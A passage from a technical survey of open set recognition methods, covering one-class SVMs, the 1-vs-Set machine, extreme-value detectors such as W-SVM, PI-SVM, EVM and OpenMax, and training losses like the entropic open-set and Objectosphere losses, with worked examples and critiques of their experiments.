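where the weights α_i are non-negative and sum to one. If r is the distance from x to its nearest training example, the score is at most exp(−γr²). The machine can therefore accept x only if r² ≤ (1/γ) ln(1/ρ). With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, nothing more than 1.52 units from a training example gets through. When ν = 1, all the weights are equal and the score is a Parzen density estimate up to a constant factor.

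Scheirer and colleagues trace the early use of one-class SVMs in computer vision to image retrieval, where Chen and others argued that positive examples cluster but negative ones can belong to any class. Manevitz and Yousef classified news documents accurately with one-class SVMs but found the results sensitive to the kernel and its parameters. Zhou and Huang observed that Gaussian kernels often overfit the training data. Tuning the settings on negative examples from the whole dataset would hide the problem, and Scheirer and colleagues call this inappropriate for a one-class model.

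### Transduction for open-set faces

In *Open Set Face Recognition Using Transduction* (2005), Li and Wechsler proposed a nearest-neighbour method for naming enrolled people and rejecting strangers. Transduction here means reasoning directly from stored examples to the new one, without first fitting a general classifier.

The method tries each enrolled person's name on a new photograph. For each name, it calculates a "strangeness", which is the total distance to the nearest photographs of that person divided by the total distance to the nearest photographs of other people. It then compares this value with the strangeness of the enrolled photographs to get a p-value for the name. If one name's p-value stands out enough from the rest, the system returns that name, and otherwise it rejects the photograph. The method sets the threshold by treating each enrolled person in turn as a stranger, so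 it needs no photographs of real strangers.

Dividing the distance to the nearest match by the distance to the nearest photograph of someone else makes faraway photographs look strange under every name. If one person's photographs lie near −1 and another's near +1, a photograph 0.1 from its nearest match and 2 from the other person has a strangeness of 0.05. For a photograph at 1,000, the lower of the two strangeness values is 999/1,001, or about 0.998, so it looks strange under both names, whereas softmax is almost certain of one class.

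A simplified version with one neighbour and a fixed cut-off c below 1 has a bounded accepted region. If D is the distance from the matching photograph to the nearest photograph of someone else, an accepted photograph can lie at most cD/(1 − c) from its match, which equals D when c = 0.5. A person whose photographs lie far from everyone else's therefore gets a large accepted region, even if those photographs are tightly clustered.

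### Whether the older tools already solved the problem

Scheirer and colleagues wrote that existing algorithms did not address open set recognition well. This criticism holds for linear SVMs and thresholds on class probabilities, since both accept inputs at any distance from the training data. It is too broad for density thresholds and Gaussian one-class SVMs, which by construction accept inputs only within a bounded region. Scheirer and colleagues themselves say that RBF kernels have a bounded volume. They fault the one-class SVM for generalising poorly to new members of the class and for not fitting the class tightly enough.

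One-class models are less useful when there are several known classes. A single density or one-class SVM fitted to all of them together can reject an owl but cannot tell a shirt from a shoe. With a separate model for each class, two models may accept the same input. Their scores may not be comparable, because each one-class SVM has its own w and ρ, so the larger score need not indicate the more likely class.

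An ordinary classifier placed behind a density threshold would both assign inputs to classes and bound open space. The 2013 definition covers one class of interest at a time, so it doesn't require this combination. Under that definition, a one-class model with a Gaussian kernel is a candidate solution, and its quality depends on how well it trades open space against training errors.

### How the 1-vs-Set machine works

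With the 1-vs-Set machine, Scheirer and colleagues tried to make that trade explicitly. The method starts from a linear SVM, either one-class or binary, with the binary version trained on the class of interest and some negative classes. The binary SVM finds the plane that separates the two groups with the widest margin by minimising ½‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1, where y_i is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Its score, w·x + b, increases steadily as an input gets farther from the plane on the positive side, and an ordinary SVM accepts every input with a positive score.

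The machine then scores every training example and sorts the scores. It adds a second plane parallel to the first, so that the positive examples lie in the slab between them. It accepts only inputs that fall between the near plane, which faces the negative examples, and the far plane, which is behind the positive ones.

Next, a greedy search moves each plane from one training score to the next, inwards or outwards, as long as the total cost falls. If W is the width of the slab and D is the width needed to hold all the positive examples, the main part of the open space cost is

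W/D + D/W.

The first term penalises a slab that is too wide, and the second penalises one that is too narrow. Their sum is smallest, at 2, when W equals D, and rises to 2.5 if the slab is half or twice that width. Users can add penalties for the space immediately around each plane. The search also takes into account errors on the training data, which Scheirer and colleagues prefer to measure with the inverse of the F-measure. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted inputs that are positive, and recall, the share of positive inputs that the machine accepts.

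Suppose a slab holds all ten positive examples but also four negatives. Its F-measure is 0.833, so without the optional penalties the objective is 2 + 1/0.833 = 3.20, where 2 is the width term. Narrowing the slab to 80% of that width might remove three of the negatives and one positive. The width term then rises to 2.05, but the F-measure rises to 0.9 and the objective falls to 3.16, so the search selects the narrower slab.

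A final step adjusts the two planes, using a setting called a pressure for each. Scheirer and colleagues kept the pressures separate because unknown negatives are more likely to lie close to the near plane, while new positives may fall slightly beyond the far one. If no training example lies beyond the far plane, which they say is relatively common, the machine moves that plane outwards by the far pressure times D. With the default pressure of 4, a slab fitted to positive scores between 1 and 2 would extend to 6. This is far wider than the slab the search selected, but still bounded, unlike the range of an ordinary SVM.

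Cevikalp and Triggs had already used a slab around positive data in 2012, followed by a one-class SVM to filter out false detections. Scheirer and colleagues added the objective that weighs the slab's width against training errors.

### The experiments

To test object recognition, Scheirer and colleagues trained their machines on Caltech 256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. The positive test images also came from Caltech 256, and the negative ones from ImageNet. They built one "universe" of 88 randomly chosen classes and another of 212, took each class in turn as the class of interest, and repeated the process five times with different random selections.

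| | 88 classes | 212 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive training images | 70 | 30 |
| Negative training images | 14 from each of 5 classes | 5 from each of 6 classes |
| Positive test images | 30 | 30 |
| Negative test images | 435 | 6,330 |

The experiments used two older kinds of image features, one based on edge directions and the other on local texture. Machines were compared by F-measure because accuracy is misleading when negatives dominate. In the smaller universe, rejecting every image gives an accuracy of 93.5% and an F-measure of 0. Accepting every image gives an F-measure of 0.12 in the smaller universe and 0.009 in the larger one.

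In paired t-tests on the F-measures, the 1-vs-Set machines beat other linear machines in all but one comparison. The binary version also beat SVMs with RBF kernels in all but one. The one-class version did better than the binary one for 27 of the 88 classes, so negative examples did not always help.

These tests show a consistent direction but not the size of the improvement, and the p-values probably overstate the certainty because the five cycles reused the same classes and many of the same images. The baselines also used default settings. For the one-class SVM, this meant ν = 0.5, which lets the boundary exclude up to half of the positive training images. The binary 1-vs-Set machine had a higher F-measure than the linear SVM on all 25 classes that Scheirer and colleagues plotted, but they had chosen the 25 on which their machine scored highest.

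Scheirer and colleagues took the negatives from ImageNet to avoid the biases of a single collection, since a model can learn what is typical of one dataset's negatives. But all the positive test images came from the training collection, so the experiment has the same weakness as other tests that take their unknowns from a second dataset.

All three binary machines got worse as openness rose. At 82% openness, the highest level, the 1-vs-Set machine made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than the linear SVM and 10,377 fewer than the RBF SVM. Compared with the linear SVM, its false acceptance rate was about 21 percentage points lower if the counts cover one cycle through the classes (38,280 negative test images), or about 4 points lower if they cover all five (191,400 images).

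The constant b in a binary SVM's score may explain the RBF machine's poor result. The kernel fades with distance, so the score far from all the data tends to b. If b is positive, the machine accepts all of distant open space. Bounding the accepted region requires a negative b as well as a Gaussian kernel, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that b is negative.

Scheirer and colleagues also tested face verification on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of public figures. They enrolled the 12 people with at least 50 images each and drew 82 impostors from the rest. With only the enrolled people, the 1-vs-Set machine and the linear SVM had similarly high F-measures. Once impostors were added, the 1-vs-Set machine was significantly better at every level of openness. This result supports the method more strongly than the object experiment does, because the enrolled people and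 the impostors came from the same collection.

### What the linear slab leaves unsolved

The comparison with a linear SVM does not isolate the effect of the second plane, because the 1-vs-Set machine also moves the first. An ordinary SVM with its threshold adjusted to maximise the training F-measure might have gained some of the same improvement.

The slab still covers unlimited open space, because it is bounded in only one direction in the feature space. With 3,780 features, an input can move any distance in the other 3,779 directions without changing its score. Scheirer and colleagues called the machine a first step and proposed extending it to RBF kernels, although linear kernels had given better results in their experiments.

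Several known classes would need a slab for each, and any two slabs that are not parallel intersect. Both machines accept an input in the intersection, and their yes-or-no outputs give no basis for choosing between the two classes. Verification avoids this problem because a person claims one identity, so only the machine for that identity is needed.

The position of the far plane depends heavily on the most extreme training scores. Suppose that 69 positive examples score between 1 and 2, and one unusual photograph, also a positive example, scores 4. The data width is then 3 instead of 1, and a far pressure of 4 moves the plane out to 16. Without that photograph, the plane would be at 6. The search is unlikely to exclude the outlier, because shrinking the slab to a width of 1 raises the width term from 2 to 3.33 and leaves out a positive example. The machine has no statistical model of how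 far the scores of a class should extend, so it cannot determine whether a score of 4 is plausible.

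## Extreme value detectors, from support vector machines to OpenMax

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample, provides a way to model the edge of a class, which the 1-vs-Set machine lacked. Researchers applied it first to the scores of support vector machines (SVMs) and then to the outputs of deep networks.

### Modelling the edge of a class

Most examples of a class lie near its centre, so a curve fitted to all of them mainly describes the centre. The shape of its far tail depends on which family of curves the researcher chose. For example, a normal and a logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation look much alike near the centre, but a score more than four standard deviations above the mean is about 22 times as likely under the logistic one. Extreme value methods avoid this problem by fitting a curve only to the most extreme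 training examples.

The Fisher–Tippett theorem narrows the choice of curve. It concerns the largest of n independent draws from a distribution, shifted and rescaled as n grows. If the distribution of this maximum approaches a limit that is more than a single point, the limit is a Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull distribution. Reversing the signs gives the corresponding result for the smallest value. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) compares the theorem with the central limit theorem, which explains why many sums of random quantities are close to normal.

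Distances cannot be negative, so Rudd and colleagues conclude that the smallest distances follow a Weibull distribution. A lower bound alone does not guarantee this, because some distributions thin out so quickly near the bound that their minima follow a Gumbel distribution instead. The theorem also describes the single most extreme value in each of many samples, whereas a detector usually fits the curve to several of the most extreme values in one training set. The Weibull form is therefore an approximation, though it is better justified than a curve chosen for convenience.

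Suppose the edge of a class lies at a Weibull-distributed distance from some reference point. The probability that an input at distance d still falls inside the edge is then

exp(−(d/λ)^κ).

The scale λ is the distance at which this inclusion probability has fallen to 0.37, and the shape κ determines how abruptly it falls. With λ = 2 and κ = 3, the probability is 0.88 at distance 1, 0.37 at distance 2 and 0.0003 at distance 4.

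| Distance | κ = 1 | κ = 3 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.0003 | almost 0 |

### Compact abating probability

*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) introduced the compact abating probability model, in which the probability of class membership decreases as an input moves from the known data towards open space. A threshold on this probability limits how far from the data a classifier can accept an input.

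For example, suppose that the probability never exceeds exp(−(r/2)³), where r is the distance to the nearest training example. A threshold of 0.1 then excludes every input more than 2.64 units from the training data. With n training examples, the accepted region fits inside n balls of that radius, so its volume is finite however large the universe is. It therefore meets the 2019 requirement of bounded open space risk.

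Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, show that a high enough threshold removes the open space risk. If open space begins 1 unit from the data in the example above, any threshold above 0.88 is enough. They warn that such a classifier may generalise poorly or not at all. With that threshold, the classifier in the example would reject a new member of the class that lies 1.1 units from the nearest training example.

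They also prove that the bound holds for weighted sums of such models, if no weight is negative, and for models that first apply a linear transformation to the features. The bound can become very loose if the transformation drops some features. Changing the value of a dropped feature doesn't change the input's probability, so the accepted region extends along that feature as far as the feature space does.

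### W-SVM

Scheirer, Jain and Boult used the idea in the Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM), which combines a one-class SVM with a binary SVM. The one-class SVM has a bounded accepted region when it uses a Gaussian kernel, and the binary SVM is better at separating the known classes from each other. The method has four steps.

1. For each known class, train a one-class SVM on that class's examples and convert its score into a probability.
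2. Train a binary SVM with a Gaussian kernel to separate the class from all the other known classes.
3. Fit one extreme value curve to the binary scores of the positive examples and another to those of the negative examples. The positive curve gives the probability that an input belongs to the class, and the negative curve gives the probability that it does not belong to the other known classes.
4. For a new input, rule out every class whose one-class probability is too low. For each remaining class, multiply the two probabilities from step 3. Return the class with the largest product, or "unknown" if even that product falls below a threshold.

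Suppose a shirt passes the one-class test for both "shirt" and "coat". "Shirt" gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, for a product of 0.72, and "coat" gets 0.5 and 0.6, for a product of 0.30, so the system answers "shirt". If an owl far from all the training data also got 0.9 and 0.8 for "shirt", the one-class SVM would still rule out that label.

Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) point out in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* that the bound on open space therefore comes from the one-class SVM. The extreme value curves make the scores of different classes comparable but do not limit the accepted region.

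Scheirer, Jain and Boult report that the W-SVM was significantly better than the leading methods of the time at open set object detection and character recognition. It needs two SVMs for every class, so it takes a lot of computation. VAST Lab, the University of Colorado group that developed many of these detectors, describes it as generally more accurate and more computationally intensive than the PI-SVM, a simpler related method.

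### PI-SVM

*Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (Jain, Scheirer and Boult, 2014) presents the PI-SVM, which models only the positive examples. Platt scaling, the usual way to turn SVM scores into probabilities, fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of positive and negative examples. This treats every input as a member of one group or the other. But an input that belongs to no known negative class may not belong to the positive class either.

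Jain and colleagues illustrate the problem with handwritten digits. An SVM with Platt scaling classifies about 98% of digits correctly when trained on all ten. When it is trained only on the digits 0 to 5 and tested on all ten, its accuracy drops sharply, even with a threshold for rejecting uncertain inputs.

The PI-SVM trains a binary SVM with a Gaussian kernel for each class and collects the positive scores of that class's training examples. It keeps the lowest of these, which lie closest to the decision boundary, and fits a Weibull distribution to them. The probability of inclusion for a score s is

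1 − exp(−((s − τ)/λ)^κ),

where τ is a fitted starting point below which the probability is zero. Unlike the distance curve above, this one rises, because a higher SVM score means a better match. The system multiplies each class's value by the prior probability of the class, picks the largest result and rejects the input if it is below a threshold. The results need not sum to one, so all of them can be low together.

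The scores come from near the boundary partly because an SVM's scores are a poor guide to probabilities elsewhere. The cause is sparsity, since an SVM depends on only some of its training examples, the support vectors.

The PI-SVM does not always bound open space. Its inclusion probability follows a Weibull curve that falls with the SVM score, but with a Gaussian kernel, the score far from the data approaches a constant b, known as the bias, which can be positive. With Weibull parameters τ = 0, λ = 1 and κ = 2, a bias of 0.5 gives every distant input an inclusion probability of about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.1, with the prior left out, accepts all of distant open space. If b is −0.5 instead, distant inputs have an inclusion probability of zero.

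### The sign of the bias

Mendes Júnior and colleagues formalized this observation by proving that an SVM with a Gaussian kernel accepts a bounded region if and only if its bias b is negative. Despite the theorem's wording, the region may or may not be bounded when b = 0, because the score far from the data then approaches zero from above or below, depending on the training data.

Their open-set SVM, first called the specialized SVM, changes the training objective to

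½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i + βb.

The first two terms are those of an ordinary SVM, where C sets the penalty for training examples on the wrong side of the margin. The new term rewards a lower bias, and β sets the size of the reward. The weights on the positive and negative examples have equal totals in an ordinary SVM, but the new term makes the positive total larger by β. Mendes Júnior and colleagues search for a good β and discard any setting that gives a non-negative bias. They have no proof that the chosen setting will also give a negative bias on the full training set, but it always did in their experiments.

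Ordinary SVMs often have a negative bias anyway. Mendes Júnior and colleagues found one in most of the SVMs they trained to separate one class from all the others, and in about half of those they trained to separate two classes. They suggest this is because a larger and more varied set of negatives tends to surround the positive class. In their 2013 object experiments, Scheirer and colleagues trained each SVM on equal numbers of positive and negative images. This balance is consistent with the possibility that positive biases explain the Gaussian-kernel SVM's weak results in those experiments.

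In their main test, Mendes Júnior and colleagues ran the open-set SVM on about twenty datasets, with 3, 6, 9 or 12 known classes and ten random selections of classes for each setting. One measure was normalised accuracy, the average of the accuracy on known inputs and the accuracy on unknown inputs. A system that rejects everything scores 0.5 on this measure, so they added a version based on the harmonic mean, which gives such a system 0. The open-set SVM ranked first on most of the six measures, but the PI-SVM and the Extreme Value Machine followed closely. The open-set SVM's clearest advantages are its simpler method and guaranteed bound.

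Some of these tests were easier than they appear. For CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the features came from networks trained on all ten classes, including the ones later treated as unknown. Mendes Júnior and colleagues avoided this overlap for ImageNet by using 360 classes that the network had not been trained on.

### The Extreme Value Machine

Rudd and colleagues' Extreme Value Machine (EVM) models the boundary around each training example directly from its distances to examples of other classes, without using an SVM.

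1. For each training example x_i, find a fixed number of the nearest examples that belong to other classes.
2. Halve these distances. Each half-distance shows where the boundary would lie if it ran midway between x_i and one of those negatives.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the half-distances. This gives x_i its own scale λ_i and shape κ_i.
4. For a new input x, compute the inclusion probability exp(−(‖x − x_i‖/λ_i)^κ_i) for every x_i. The score of a class is the largest value among its examples, or the average of the few largest.
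5. Return the class with the highest score, or "unknown" if that score is below a threshold.

Suppose the negatives nearest to a training example lie 3 to 5 units away. The half-distances run from 1.5 to 2.5, and a fit might give λ = 2 and κ = 3. An input 1 unit away from the example has an inclusion probability of 0.88, and one 4 units away has 0.0003.

Each example's reach adapts to how crowded its surroundings are, whereas a Gaussian kernel normally has the same width everywhere. But the reach depends only on the negatives. If all the examples of a class lie within 1 unit of each other and the nearest negatives are about 100 units away, the half-distances are still about 50. With λ = 50 and κ = 3, an unknown input 30 units from an example has an inclusion probability of 0.81. Li and Wechsler's transduction method has a similar weakness with people whose photographs lie far from everyone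 else's.

*Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (2017), which applies the EVM to deep face features, replaces the factor of one half with an adjustable multiplier. Multiplying all the distances by a constant changes λ in the same proportion and leaves κ unchanged, so a multiplier of 0.25 would reduce λ from 2 to 1 in the example above. A smaller multiplier shrinks every example's region but doesn't correct the advantage of isolated classes.

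#### Reducing the model

Storing a curve for every training example takes a lot of memory, so the EVM keeps only a subset, called extreme vectors. One example covers another of the same class, making it redundant, if it gives it an inclusion probability of at least 0.5. Finding the smallest subset that covers the whole class is the set cover problem, which has no known fast exact method, so the EVM repeatedly picks the example that covers the most examples not yet covered.

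Suppose five examples lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, all with λ = 2 and κ = 3. Each covers everything within 1.77 units. The examples at 1 and 3 cover three examples each and all five together, so two curves are enough. But the greedy method may start with the example at 2, which also covers three, and then need two more curves to cover 0 and 4.

Reducing the model lowers accuracy only slightly on the Letter dataset, which describes images of the 26 capital letters with 16 features each. With all 26 letters known, the full model classified 96% of the test examples correctly. Rudd and colleagues obtained similar accuracy with 40% of the training points, and 92% accuracy with 10% of them.

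The model can also learn new classes without retraining from scratch. Each update fits curves using the new batch and the stored extreme vectors, then reduces the model again.

#### Results on letters and ImageNet

For the open set test, Rudd and colleagues used 15 letters as known classes and gradually added the other 11 as unknowns, repeating this over 20 random selections. The W-SVM had a slightly higher F-measure than the EVM, and both did better than the other methods. As a share of the training set, the EVM stored about a tenth as many points as the SVM-based models.

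The rejection threshold was set to half the openness of each test, to match earlier work. With all 26 letters in the test, the threshold was about 0.07. Calculating it requires the number of unknown classes, which a deployed system would not know.

The ImageNet test began with 50 known classes and added new ones in groups of 50 until there were 200. Each stage also included between 0 and 200 unknown classes. Each image was represented by 4,096 numbers from AlexNet, an early deep network. The main comparison was with Bendale and Boult's nearest non-outlier method, which measures an input's distance to each class's mean and rejects inputs that are too far away. The EVM had much higher accuracy and F-measure at every stage, and it retained 25% to 29% of the training points. A third method, based on density estimates, had processed fewer than 40 images after 24 hours, and Rudd and colleagues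 estimated that its training would take about 18 years.

The standard AlexNet trains on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge, and this test drew its unknown classes from the same collection. The network's features were therefore probably shaped by the unknown classes, which makes those classes easier to reject than ones the network had never seen.

The EVM also lost its bound on open space in this test, because Rudd and colleagues replaced Euclidean distance, which had worked poorly, with the angle between feature vectors. Scaling up a vector does not change its angle to other vectors, so an accepted input stays accepted however far it moves from the origin in the same direction.

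### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) applies extreme value theory to the logits of a trained network. Its method, OpenMax, replaces softmax with a calculation that includes an unknown class, and it doesn't require retraining the network.

OpenMax treats an image's logits, which Bendale and Boult call activations, as a pattern. A photograph of a great white shark produces a high logit for that class, fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, and a low logit for baseballs. An image from an unknown class may produce one high logit without the rest of the pattern.

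The calibration stage records the normal pattern for each class.

1. Take the training images of the class that the network classifies correctly.
2. Average their logit vectors to get the mean activation vector.
3. Measure the distance from each image's logit vector to this mean.
4. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest of these distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.

The fit for class i gives the curve W_i(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_i)/λ_i)^κ_i), which rises from 0 to 1 and is used as the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier. This curve does not follow directly from the Fisher–Tippett theorem, because the Weibull limit for maxima reaches 1 at a finite distance, whereas this curve keeps rising as d increases.

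#### Reweighting the logits

For a new image, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top α of them, with α = 10 in the main experiments. The class at rank i has logit v_i, and the image lies at distance d_i from its mean vector. Its weight is

ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) W_i(d_i).

Classes below the top α keep a weight of 1. OpenMax multiplies each logit by its weight and gives everything it removes to the unknown class:

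new logit = ω_i v_i, unknown logit = Σ (1 − ω_i) v_i.

OpenMax then applies softmax to all the new logits, including the unknown one. It rejects the image if the unknown class has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The paper's printed weight formula has exp(−((d − τ_i)/λ_i)^κ_i) in place of W_i(d_i), which would make the weight rise with distance. This would cut the leading class's logit by up to 90% for a typical image of that class, but leave it unchanged for a very distant image. The paper's text describes the factor as the cumulative Weibull probability, which rises with distance, so the version given here matches the method.

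Suppose a network with three classes produces logits of 8, 5 and 1. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 95%. If the OpenMax weights are 0.3, 0.9 and 1, the revised logits are 2.4, 4.5 and 1, and the unknown class receives the amount removed from the first two, 5.6 + 0.5 = 6.1.

| Class | Logit | Softmax | Weight | New logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 95% | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2% |
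| Second | 5 | 5% | 0.9 | 4.5 | 16% |
| Third | 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Unknown | | | | 6.1 | 81% |

OpenMax rejects the image. It also reorders the known classes, because the image fits the second class's pattern much better than the first's.

#### A dependence on the size of the logits

Subtracting 10 from every logit that a network produces does not change its softmax scores. The mean vectors shift by the same amount, so the Euclidean distances from them and the OpenMax weights also stay the same. But the logits in the example become −2, −5 and −9, and OpenMax revises them to −0.6, −4.5 and −9. The unknown class now receives −1.4 − 0.5 = −1.9. OpenMax gives the first class a probability of 77% and the unknown class only 21%, so it accepts the image unless the probability threshold is higher than 77%.

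The two networks would produce the same softmax scores, but OpenMax would give different results for the same image. When a known class has a negative logit, moving part of it to the unknown class raises the known class's logit and lowers the unknown class's. OpenMax works as intended when the leading logits are positive, but training with softmax does not ensure that they are.

This matters because Bendale and Boult state a theorem that OpenMax bounds open space risk in logit space. Their proof relies on W_i rising with distance. Suppose α = 3 and an input has logits −t, −2t and −3t. When t is large, the input is very far from every mean vector, and the weights are close to 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The leading class then gets a score of about −0.33t and the unknown class about −1.33t, so OpenMax accepts the input with confidence that increases with t. The bound therefore requires a restriction on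 negative logits, which the algorithm does not include.

### The ImageNet test of OpenMax

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on an AlexNet that had trained on the 1,000 classes of the 2012 ImageNet challenge. The test set contained 80,000 images:

- 50,000 validation images from the known classes
- 15,000 images from 360 classes that appeared in the 2010 challenge but not in the 2012 one
- 15,000 fooling images, which are artificial images that people cannot recognise but that networks classify with high confidence

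The unseen classes came from an earlier edition of the same collection, so image style was less likely to distinguish them from the known classes. The network had not trained on them.

OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-Set machine trained on the same logits. The 1-vs-Set result is a weak baseline because AlexNet, which classified about 57.1% of the validation images correctly, would have an F-measure of about 0.53 with no reject option under Bendale and Boult's definition.

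OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network with no threshold. Combining these counts with the validation accuracy gives the approximate share of the whole test set that each method handled correctly.

| System | Images handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Network that never rejects | 36% |
| System that rejects everything | 37.5% |
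| Softmax with its best threshold | 44% |
| OpenMax | 48% |

OpenMax gained about 4 percentage points over a simple threshold but still handled more than half of the images wrongly. Many of those errors were confusions between known classes, which rejection cannot turn into correct labels.

The gain also depended on the mix of unknown images, half of which were fooling images. OpenMax was especially good at rejecting these. The process that creates a fooling image raises the logit of one class without reproducing the pattern of logits that normally goes with it, and OpenMax measures that pattern. Real photographs of unseen classes were harder to reject. Some that it accepted came from classes very close to a known one, and others looked like a known object although their class was unrelated.

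OpenMax also rejected many images from known classes that the network had misclassified, often because they contained several objects. A rejected image can therefore be an unusual example of a known class. For example, one photograph labeled "agama", a type of lizard, also showed a jeep. OpenMax rejected the agama pattern for the whole image and ranked "jeep" highest, with a probability of 0.26. When Bendale and Boult cropped the image around each object, OpenMax accepted both crops with the correct labels.

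### Choosing the size of the tail

Anyone using an extreme value detector must choose how many examples to count as extreme. Too few make the fit unstable, and too many include examples from the centre of the class. Rudd and colleagues write that extreme value theory offers no principled way to choose this number, and that the choice accounts for most of the variation in the EVM's performance.

| Detector and data | Size of the tail | Share of the data |
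|---|---|---|
| PI-SVM | 1.5 × the number of positive support vectors | varies |
| EVM, letters | 75 | 0.5% |
| EVM, first 50 ImageNet classes | 33,998 | about half |
| OpenMax, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 20 per class | under 2% for a typical class |

The share for OpenMax is calculated from the data released with its code, in which Bendale and Boult give one class as an example. The network correctly classified 1,224 of that class's 1,300 training images, and 20 of those 1,224 is 1.6%.

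It is hard to regard half of a dataset as extreme values. Rudd and colleagues argue that a space with more dimensions has more directions in which a class can have an edge. They divide the tail size by the product of the numbers of features and classes and get about 0.17 for both datasets, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. The ImageNet figure is 33,998/(4,096 × 50). For the letters, 75/(16 × 26) gives 0.18, but only 15 of the 26 letters were known during training, and using 15 gives 0.31. When the tail is half the dataset, the EVM's tail fit is best seen as a flexible curve whose parameters come from validation, with little support from extreme value theory.

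Tail size in OpenMax acts partly as a second threshold, because a larger tail makes the detector reject more images of every kind. Bendale and Boult found that a larger tail helped it detect more fooling images and more images from unseen classes, but beyond a tail size of 20 the F-measure fell because the detector also rejected too many known images.

A common way to tune these settings is cross-class validation, which leaves some known classes out of training and uses them as temporary unknowns. Rudd and colleagues chose the EVM's tail size this way. Bendale and Boult propose tuning OpenMax on training images and a sample of images from other classes. In either case, the settings suit later unknowns only as far as those resemble the unknowns used for tuning.

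### What the features leave out

A statistical model of the features cannot recover information that the network has discarded. A clothing classifier only needs features that separate one garment from another, so an image of an owl may produce logits close to the mean vector for T-shirts. OpenMax then leaves those logits almost unchanged, and an EVM trained on logits gives the image a high inclusion probability for the T-shirt class. Bounds on open space risk do not apply to this image, because its logits are too close to the training data to be in open space.

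Bendale and Boult observe that OpenMax can accept inputs from unknown classes closely related to known ones. If the known classes include some kinds of shark, another kind of shark produces a similar pattern of logits and OpenMax will probably accept it. They also keep a threshold on the final probability because such images sometimes have low logits overall.

Using a single mean vector per class is another source of error. Suppose the images of a class form two groups, at −5 and +5 along some direction. Their mean is 0, where the class has no images, so an unknown input at 0 looks more typical than any real member. Bendale and Boult expect a good network to give similar logits to different views of the same object, and they suggest using several means per class when it does not. The EVM avoids this problem because it builds its regions around individual examples.

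The theorems about open space also apply to the space in which the detector measures distance. Bendale and Boult's result on transformed features covers only linear transformations, and deep networks are nonlinear. When someone deliberately manipulates an image, distance in feature space does not correspond to distance in image space.

### Use with current networks

OpenMax needs only the logits of a trained classifier, so it can run on a modern network as easily as on AlexNet. The open-source library pytorch-ood includes a version, *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*, which sets a default tail of 25 and revises the top 10 classes. It returns the value for the unknown class as a detection score, which users can compare with other detectors by AUROC. According to a warning in the code, libmr, the package that fits the Weibull distributions, is broken and must be installed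 manually. Replacing libmr may change the results, because its fits differ slightly from those of other statistical packages, according to the notes with the original code.

More recent detectors for ImageNet models keep only parts of this approach. Some fit a normal distribution to each feature of each class, using all the correctly classified examples, and lower the logits of inputs whose features deviate too far from it, so there is no tail size to choose. Others apply extreme value theory to the largest logits of known images to set the rejection threshold before any unknown inputs arrive.

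## Deep networks trained to leave room for unknown classes

OpenMax uses the features that ordinary training produces, and that training only needs to separate the known classes from each other. Other methods change the training to make inputs from unknown classes easier to detect. They train the network on real or generated images from outside the known classes, make it reconstruct its input, or arrange its feature space around learned reference points.

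### Losses for real background data

A network with a background class has to gather all known unknowns in one region of the feature space, even if some of them resemble a known class. To avoid this, Dhamija and colleagues proposed the entropic open-set loss, which adds no extra class. If S_c(x) is the softmax score of class c and C is the number of known classes, the loss is

J_E(x) = −log S_c(x) for an input from known class c,

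J_E(x) = −(1/C) Σ log S_c(x) for a known unknown, summing over all known classes.

The first line is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when every class has the same score, 1/C. With three classes, a known unknown with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has a loss of 1.41, while one with three equal logits has the minimum loss, 1.10. A digit classifier trained this way, with letters as the known unknowns, learns to give each of the ten digits a score of about 0.1 when the input is a letter.

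Dhamija and colleagues also noticed that unknown inputs often produce shorter feature vectors than known ones, even in an ordinary network. If the final layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zero gives equal logits, so the entropic loss already favours short vectors for known unknowns. It doesn't require them, because some long vectors also give equal logits. The Objectosphere loss therefore adds a penalty on the length of the feature vector F(x):

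J_R(x) = J_E(x) + λ max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)² for an input from a known class,

J_R(x) = J_E(x) + λ‖F(x)‖² for a known unknown.

The constant ξ is the minimum length for known inputs, and λ weights the penalty. If ξ is 50, a known input with a vector of length 40 has a penalty of 100λ, one of length 60 has none, and a known unknown of length 3 has a penalty of 9λ. The system rejects an input if its largest softmax score, or alternatively that score multiplied by the vector's length, is below a threshold.

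In tests with digits as known classes and letters as known unknowns, the average vector length was 95 for known test inputs and 32 for unknown ones after ordinary training, 50 and 1.5 with the entropic loss, and 77 and 2.2 with the Objectosphere loss. A second experiment used the CIFAR-10 classes as known classes and half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 as known unknowns. The table shows the share of known inputs each network classified correctly when the threshold accepted 1% of the unknown inputs.

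| Training | Digits known, Devanagari unknown | CIFAR-10 known, rest of CIFAR-100 unknown | CIFAR-10 known, house numbers unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no known unknowns | 7.8% | 23.4% | 46.0% |
| Background class | 75.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| Entropic open-set loss | 95.8% | 35.0% | 42.8% |
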